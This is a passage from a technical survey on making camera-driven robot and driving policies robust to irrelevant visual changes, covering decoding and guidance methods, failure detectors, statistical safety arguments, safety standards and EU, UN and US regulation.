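Another approach strengthens the target's influence on the policy and leaves the rest of the image alone. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, run the policy on the camera image o and on a copy ô with the target painted out. They then choose the action from

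π*(a) ∝ π(a | o) × (π(a | o) / π(a | ô))^α

where π(a | o) is the probability of action a and α sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose a carrot lies on the right, but the background biases the policy towards reaching left. The policy reaches right with probability 0.45 when the carrot is visible and 0.20 when it is painted out; otherwise it reaches left. The correction raises the probability of reaching right to 0.73 at α = 1 and to 0.51 at α = 0.2, the setting that worked best for π0.

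The correction leaves the background's influence in place but outweighs it by strengthening the target's. If π(a | ô) = b(a), and the visible target multiplies this by t(a), then π*(a) ∝ b(a) × t(a)^(1+α). An obstacle that appears in both images counts as background here, so the correction can also outweigh the policy's tendency to avoid it.

π0 and Octo output movements without probabilities. For these policies, the method samples 24 movements and estimates the probabilities from how they cluster. The table gives average success rates in percent over nine simulated tasks, with 300 trials per task.

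| Policy | Alone | With contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Octo | 13.8 | 17.9 |
| OpenVLA | 16.8 | 25.3 |
| π0 | 63.9 | 69.6 |

Although the method helped overall, Octo's success at closing a drawer fell from 31% to 21%. On six physical tasks, the method more than doubled π0's average success rate, though cube stacking rose only from one success in 20 trials to two. Successful attempts took 24% longer. Wu and colleagues also changed the brightness, table texture, distractors and object positions, and the corrected policies did better than the originals in every case.

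### Comparing actions with and without the instruction

Some policies look at the scene and carry out whatever task they learned there. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, built a benchmark for this fault, LIBERO-CF, which gives new but feasible instructions in the familiar LIBERO scenes. Their remedy, counterfactual action guidance, computes one movement with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

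a = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without)

At ω = 1, the robot makes the policy's ordinary movement. Suppose the policy would move the robot 10 cm left without an instruction and 2 cm left with one. At ω = 1.5, the setting used for π0 and π0.5, the robot moves 2 cm right.

The same formula can make the robot overshoot. If the instruction had already produced the correct movement of 6 cm to the right, the guided robot would move 14 cm. Fang and colleagues found that too large an ω makes the robot handle objects less accurately.

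The movement without an instruction can be obtained by running the policy itself with the text deleted, or by running a second policy trained on images alone. The table shows how often, in percent, each policy completed the task it was given and how often it completed the scene's original training task instead.

| Policy | Instructed task | Training task instead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4 | 78.6 |
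| OpenVLA-OFT, guided by a second policy | 2.1 | 41.0 |
| π0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0, guided by a second policy | 10.4 | 25.8 |
| π0.5 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| π0.5, guided by itself | 16.8 | 43.5 |
| π0.5, guided by a second policy | 21.7 | 36.2 |

With guidance, the robot did the wrong task much less often but the right task only slightly more often. Guidance may still be useful if, as Langosco and colleagues argue, competently pursuing the wrong goal can be more dangerous than acting incompetently. Fang and colleagues note that guidance cannot give a policy a skill it lacks.

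They also gave the same new instructions after removing the training task's object from the scene. Average success across the three unguided policies rose from 20% to 40%, so clearing the table as StageCraft does might help with this fault too.

π0.5 had learned one task per scene on a physical arm from 20 demonstrations. Fang and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations for four other tasks and counted successes in 40 trials.

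| Demonstrations of each other task | π0.5 | π0.5 with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 22 | 30 |

A second demonstration of each task helped about as much as guidance did, and the two worked best together. Guidance raises the time to compute each action chunk from 80 to about 130 milliseconds, and the second policy nearly doubles the memory needed.

### Adapting to new scenery

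An agent can also learn from a new scene while working in it. PAD, a method from 2020, keeps training the policy's encoder after deployment, using a task that needs no rewards. One such task is to predict which action was taken between two successive images, for which the robot's own actions provide the correct answers.

SCMA, the method of Zhou and colleagues, leaves the policy unchanged and trains a separate denoising network to turn distracting images into clean ones. There are no matching pairs of clean and distracting images to train it on, so a world model trained on the original scene predicts what the clean images should look like, given the agent's actions. The denoiser learns to produce images that match these predictions. Another network must recover the distracting image from the cleaned one, which discourages the denoiser from producing a clean but unrelated scene.

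More than one denoiser can meet this standard. Suppose a target appears on the left or the right equally often, whatever the agent does. A denoiser that always swapped the two sides would produce plausible clean images but send the agent the wrong way. The mistake shows up in the rewards, because the agent is rewarded for moving right only when the target is on the right.

This may be part of why SCMA depends so heavily on rewards. Averaged over five tasks with hard video backgrounds, it scored 841 with rewards from the new scenes and 317 without them. PAD scored 159. Without rewards, adaptation did worse than SVEA, which trains on altered images, never adapts, and scored 468.

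SCMA averaged 895 when the experimenters hid a random quarter of each image, far more than its rivals. SGQN, another agent trained on altered images, scored 276, and adding SCMA's denoiser raised its score to 519. But a denoiser can fill a hidden area only with what the clean scene usually contains, so if a person were standing in that area, the cleaned image would probably show an empty floor.

### Alarms for unfamiliar images

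The simplest run-time monitor raises an alarm whenever an image differs too much from the training images. This method works poorly for a policy that works in new scenes. If a robot succeeds in 95% of kitchens it has never seen, and the monitor raises an alarm in all of them, 95% of the alarms are false. The monitor can also fail to raise an alarm when a familiar background triggers a shortcut the policy has learned.

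Task-driven detection, which Farid and colleagues proposed in 2021, looks instead for evidence that the robot's performance has worsened. It starts from a guarantee about performance under training conditions and checks whether results in new conditions are compatible with it. Suppose a robot should fail in at most 20% of environments like those it trained in. Nine or more failures in 20 new environments would then occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so something relevant has probably changed. A new wall colour that causes no failures raises no alarm. The weakness is that the robot must fail before the method can detect a change, which is acceptable for a robot sorting parcels but not for a car.

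### Detectors that learn from failures

To predict a failure during a single attempt, a detector needs signs that appear before the failure. *FAIL-Detect*, a 2025 comparison of detectors, got its best results from RND and LogpZO, which learn the distribution of normal data and flag departures from it. The comparison covered only single-task policies. *SAFE* (2025) adapted both detectors to VLAs and found that they overfitted to their training tasks.

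*SAFE* introduces a failure detector, a small network that takes the policy's internal features as input. It learns from successful and failed runs of many tasks, with one label per run, and gives a failure score at every step. One version produces a number between 0 and 1 at each step and adds it to a running total, so the score rises as signs of trouble accumulate. Computing the score takes less than a millisecond.

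The table gives the chance, in percent, that a failed run scores higher than a successful one on simulated tasks the detectors were not trained on. Random scoring would give 50. STAC, an earlier method, checks whether successive action chunks are consistent where they overlap.

| Detector | OpenVLA | π0-FAST | π0, LIBERO | π0, SIMPLER | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | – | 85.3 | 47.9 | 62.2 | 65.1 |
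| RND | 46.9 | 81.6 | 69.4 | 65.9 | 66.0 |
| LogpZO | 52.9 | 83.1 | 73.2 | 74.7 | 71.0 |
| SAFE | 73.5 | 80.4 | 73.3 | 84.8 | 78.0 |

These figures come from comparing runs of equal length. In LIBERO, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed runs last longest. If run lengths were not matched, a detector that only measured elapsed time would look perfect.

In a test of 13 tasks on a physical arm, no failure detector scored above 64% on tasks it had not seen before. STAC also did no better than chance at detecting π0's failures in LIBERO. Consistent movement is weak evidence of success anyway, because a policy can move consistently toward the wrong goal, as the CoinRun agent did.

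Warning time matters as much as accuracy. In simulation, *SAFE* could often raise the alarm before the point at which a person judged that the run had failed. In two failed runs on the physical arm, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. An alarm this late can still save time by ending a failed run, but it cannot prevent a dropped object from breaking.

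### Calibrating the alarm

Conformal calibration uses successful runs to set how high the score may rise before the alarm sounds. Suppose an engineer records 99 successful runs, notes the most that each one's score rose above the usual level, and sorts the 99 numbers. The 90th smallest becomes the permitted margin. A new successful run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and only ten of these lie above the margin, so the false-alarm rate is at most 10%.

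The guarantee covers false alarms, not how many failures the detector catches. It also requires exchangeability, meaning that the new run is as likely as any recorded run to take each place in the ranking. Distribution shift breaks this requirement. If a new lamp raises every score slightly, successful runs that used to stay just below the threshold will cross it. If the lamp lowers the scores, the detector will miss failures. When *SAFE* calibrated on some tasks and tested on others, false alarms exceeded the chosen rate on three of five benchmarks.

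In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) try to fix this by running the policy with added distractors and reworded instructions, then training and calibrating the detector on those runs. They report F1 averaged over nine thresholds. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught.

| Detector | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, physical | π0-FAST, physical |
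|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant alarm | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in all four settings, but with π0 on the physical robot, both scored below a detector that sounds the alarm on every run. Such a detector is useless in practice because it never lets the robot work, and it scored well here only because more than half of the runs failed. It misses no failures, though, and the low scores of SAFECAST and SAFE mean that they missed many. The varied runs help only to the extent that they resemble the changes the robot will meet, and data augmentation in training has the same limit.

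When failures are rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. If a robot fails 5% of its tasks, a detector that catches 80% of failures and also flags 10% of successes would give 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones in 1,000 tasks. An operator who has checked dozens of false alarms may stop checking new ones.

A detector that reads the policy's own features can also miss an obstacle that the encoder leaves out, because the detector has no more information about the obstacle than the policy does. An independent sensor would avoid this problem.

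### After the alarm

An alarm helps only if the robot has something safe to do next. *SAFE* assumes that the robot abandons the task or that a person takes over. An arm above a table can usually stop safely, but stopping is unsafe if it is holding a hot pan over someone's hand.

A car that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle like those the two BlueCruise cars hit. Pulling onto the hard shoulder is safer, but the car has to find the shoulder, possibly with the same cameras that caused the alarm. Handing over to a driver takes time, and a car at 75 mph covers about 100 metres in three seconds. In Tesla's poor-visibility crashes, the warnings came too late or not at all.

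False alarms also do more harm on the road. A robot arm loses only a few seconds when it pauses needlessly, so engineers can set a low threshold and accept many pauses. But a car that brakes needlessly may be hit from behind, so its engineers face the same trade-off as with phantom braking, unless the car can respond more mildly, for example by slowing gradually while it checks another sensor.

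## Turning test results into a safety argument

To turn a success rate from past trials into a claim about safety in future use, a developer has to estimate how often the policy fails under each test condition, how often each condition will occur in use, and how much harm the failures could do. These estimates go into a safety case, which *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, describes as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. For camera-driven policies, the weakest step is usually going from test conditions to conditions of use, because it requires a list of the conditions that matter.

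### What a number of trials can establish

Suppose a robot arm succeeds in 15 of 20 trials. Its observed success rate is 75%, but policies with quite different true rates could produce the same count. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true rate in about 95% of such experiments. With n trials, an observed rate p and z = 1.96, a common formula for it is

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

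For 15 successes in 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 53% to 89%. Narrowing it to five percentage points on either side takes about 290 trials. Many physical experiments on robot policies use 10 to 20 trials per condition, which is enough to detect a collapse in performance but not to distinguish a policy with an 80% success rate from one with a 70% success rate.

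A test without any failures also leaves the true failure rate uncertain. If that rate is q, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n. After 300 independent trials with no failures, the bound is about 1%. At that failure rate, a robot that does 200 tasks a day would fail twice a day on average. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 470 trials in total to reach the same bound.

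Claims about rare harms need far more evidence. US roads have recently seen about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing directly that a driverless car does no worse would take about 250 million miles without a death. Retraining the network produces a different policy that can fail in new ways, as the repaired taxiing system did, so strictly the count of miles starts again from zero.

These formulas assume independent trials, and a hidden dependence on the scenery breaks that assumption. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 in each of ten kitchens, and the policy relies on something that makes it work in some kitchens and fail in others. The effective sample size is then only ten. Even if the policy succeeds in all ten kitchens, that result is compatible with failure in up to 26% of kitchens. Another thousand trials in the same ten kitchens would not lower that figure.

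### Weighting failures by exposure

The failure rate in use depends on how common each condition is. If condition c makes up a share w(c) of use and the policy fails at rate f(c) in it, the total failure rate is

F = Σ w(c) · f(c)

Suppose a policy succeeds in 98% of tasks without glare and 60% of tasks with glare, and 2% of tasks have glare. Then the overall failure rate is F = 0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 40% = 2.76%. The 2% of tasks with glare account for 29% of the failures.

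The estimate of exposure, meaning how often a condition occurs, can matter more than the estimate of performance under that condition. If the 60% success rate under glare came from 12 successes in 20 trials, its confidence interval runs from 39% to 78%, which puts the total failure rate between 2.4% and 3.2%. If the success rate is 60% but glare occurs 5% of the time instead of 2%, the total failure rate is 3.9%. Exposure also varies with place and season, so a figure from one city may be wrong for another.

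The sum omits any condition that nobody listed. Suppose a new type of lamp appears in 1% of tasks and the policy fails in half of them. The true failure rate is then about 3.2%, but the calculation still gives 2.76%, and more trials in normal light and glare would only make the wrong figure more precise. The sum also counts a dropped towel and a crushed finger equally, so a safety case needs separate rates for failures that could injure someone.

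### Standards for failures without a fault

The main functional safety standard for cars, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a software bug. But a car may brake for a shadow even when every part is working as its designers intended. ISO 21448 (2022) addresses this gap by covering hazards caused by an inadequate specification, limits on what the system can do, or foreseeable misuse.

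The central concept of ISO 21448 is the triggering condition, a circumstance that sets off unsafe behaviour without any fault. The developer looks for the system's weaknesses and for conditions that could expose them, estimates the risk, and changes the system or restricts its use if the risk is too high. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer runs specific tests for known hazardous scenarios, but has to search for unknown ones, for instance with long drives or randomly generated scenes, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

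The shadow in the aircraft study was an unknown triggering condition until Fremont and colleagues found it. The framework suits spurious features well but provides no way to find them. An engineer can often work out from a radar's design that metal plates will confuse it, but cannot tell from a neural network's design that it relies on the colour of a wall.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for AI components in road vehicles. Developers following it derive safety requirements for the learned component, specify and check the data used to train and test it, argue from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep monitoring the component in use. The data requirements are the most relevant to shortcuts, because developers can check whether a background or camera angle predicts the action, though they still have to choose which features to check.

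UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products that operate without human supervision, requires a full safety case. It lists many hazards and pitfalls, including some specific to machine learning, and the developer must address each one or explain why it does not apply. It also calls for independent assessment and for measurements in service that could show whether an assumption in the safety case is false. None of these standards specifies how many altered scenes to test or what success rate every policy must achieve.

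### Limiting where the system works

A developer can also exclude a dangerous condition from the system's operational design domain instead of making the policy handle it. The domain specifies the roads, weather, lighting and other conditions in which the developer intends the system to work. A car can use a map to avoid unsuitable roads and a clock to avoid driving at night. Glare is harder to exclude because the car has to detect it, perhaps with the cameras that the glare has impaired.

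A developer can exclude a specific condition only after learning that it is harmful. Before the tests on the taxiing aircraft, a cautious engineer might have restricted it to clear, bright days, which would still have allowed the afternoons when its shadow caused errors. A list of permitted objects and backgrounds would not have protected the robot in the *CUPID* example either, because the list would probably have included both white backgrounds and stacked books.

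Holding the whole environment constant avoids this problem, since it does not require knowing which features matter. This is possible in a factory but not on a city street. A factory can enclose a robot arm, fix the lamps and cameras in place and keep other objects out. Trials in that enclosure then closely resemble use, and if the policy relies on the wall's appearance, that does no harm while the wall stays the same. Repainting the enclosure or moving the robot removes this protection, so either change should require new tests.

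### Legal duties in Europe

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level" of robustness and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment. A changed background could fall under that wording, but the article specifies no test or pass mark. Instead, it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues find shortcomings in these provisions.

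The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law. Systems placed on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Selling one unit before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model.

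Even then, Article 15 will not apply directly to most machines that rely on camera-driven policies. The Act leaves cars and aircraft to their own safety laws, and the 2026 regulation moved machinery, including industrial robot arms, into the same group. Article 15 could still apply to a camera-guided surgical robot as a medical device. The regulation also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps determine which systems are high-risk. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that AI used only for convenience or performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger people's health and safety. A policy that moves a heavy arm near people would probably still count as a safety component.

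For machinery, the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the EU Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to a document from the Northern Ireland Assembly. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this temporarily leaves machinery without equivalent AI-specific rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the change spares manufacturers a second assessment and that the general safety requirements for machines still apply. Both are right, but the general requirements were not written to address hidden dependences on visual features.

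A technical standard may eventually give more detail on testing. Developers who follow a harmonised European standard are presumed to comply with the law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists robustness among the subjects for which it has requested such standards. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a catalogue entry from Germany's standards body, DIN, still lists the standard on accuracy and robustness as a draft.

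### The UN rules and the US position

In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules approved two texts on automated driving, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for such systems. One is a UN Regulation under which national authorities approve vehicles. Countries have six months to object to it under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). If no more than a fifth of them object, it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The other is Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026), which has to go through each country's own rulemaking.

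The UN Regulation and the Global Technical Regulation (GTR) both cover vehicles that can drive themselves in at least some conditions without a person watching the road. Neither covers driver assistance, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). They would therefore not apply to most of the systems in the US crash investigations, including Autopilot, BlueCruise and openpilot.

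The manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. The manufacturer's own argument and the approval authority therefore determine whether anyone tests the system by varying irrelevant parts of the image. Sidley found that authorities could demand demonstrations, audits or further tests under the draft Global Technical Regulation. The FIA, a motoring federation, regards the rules as the start of an evolving framework, not as definitive validation of the technology (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

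The United States has no comparable federal performance standard in force. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked for comments on the draft and on how it might relate to US rules. A federal agenda entry on the Office of Management and Budget's website describes a separate plan for objective and repeatable tests of driving competence, which would begin with another request for comments. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) says several bills in Congress could create a federal framework.

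The US rule on automatic emergency braking, issued in 2024, contains the closest thing to a test of invariance. It requires cars to brake for vehicles and pedestrians, and it also tests for needless braking by having the car drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars. A car could pass both of these tests and still brake for shadows. In late November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the rule's deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

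| Rule | Systems covered | Date | Tests with irrelevant visual changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI, but not cars or machinery directly | December 2027 or August 2028 | None named |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines, including robot arms | January 2027; AI requirements by August 2028 | AI requirements still to come |
| UN Regulation on automated driving | Vehicles that can drive without supervision | End of January 2027 at the earliest | Left to the safety case |
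| US rule on automatic braking | New passenger vehicles | September 2029, with a proposed delay to 2031 | Two fixed scenes |

### Average safety and shared failures

A fleet could cause fewer crashes than human drivers on average and still have a fault that affects all its cars at once. People who would accept such a fleet can argue that a crash is just as bad for its victims when it is unrelated to other crashes, and that more people die every year we wait for a system without shared faults. Many human drivers can also make errors at the same time, as they do on icy mornings. And one software update can repair a whole fleet much faster than anyone could correct a bad habit in every driver.

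Opponents can reply that the average may be unknown. Suppose human drivers in a city cause 10 serious crashes a year. A driverless fleet covering the same distance causes 5 in an ordinary year, but each year there is a 2% chance that some feature the cars rely on changes, causing 200 more crashes before the operator stops the fleet. The fleet's long-run average is 5 + 0.02 × 200 = 9 crashes a year, better than the human drivers. If the chance is 3%, the average is 11, which is worse. The probability of ten years without such an event is 82% if the annual chance is 2% and 74% if it is 3%, so ten years without one would hardly help to tell the two cases apart.

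An average can also hide a change in who gets hurt. A fleet that prevents many ordinary collisions but drives past stopped school buses would shift risk to children, who did not choose to take it. Comparing the fleet with human drivers separately in each situation would reveal this, at least for the situations on the list. The UN standard of a competent and careful driver is stricter than the human average, which includes drunk and exhausted drivers. However, it does not specify how to make the comparison. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers choose among several approaches and does not presume that any of them is better.

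For policies that rely on an unknown visual feature, the objection about unknown averages is the stronger one, because the record was collected before that feature changed. But an operator can reduce the damage without identifying the feature by trying each new version in a few cars first and being ready to stop the whole fleet quickly. In the example, the fleet is safer than human drivers only if the yearly chance of a shared failure is below 2.5%. If the operator could stop the cars after 50 extra crashes instead of 200, that threshold would rise to 10%.
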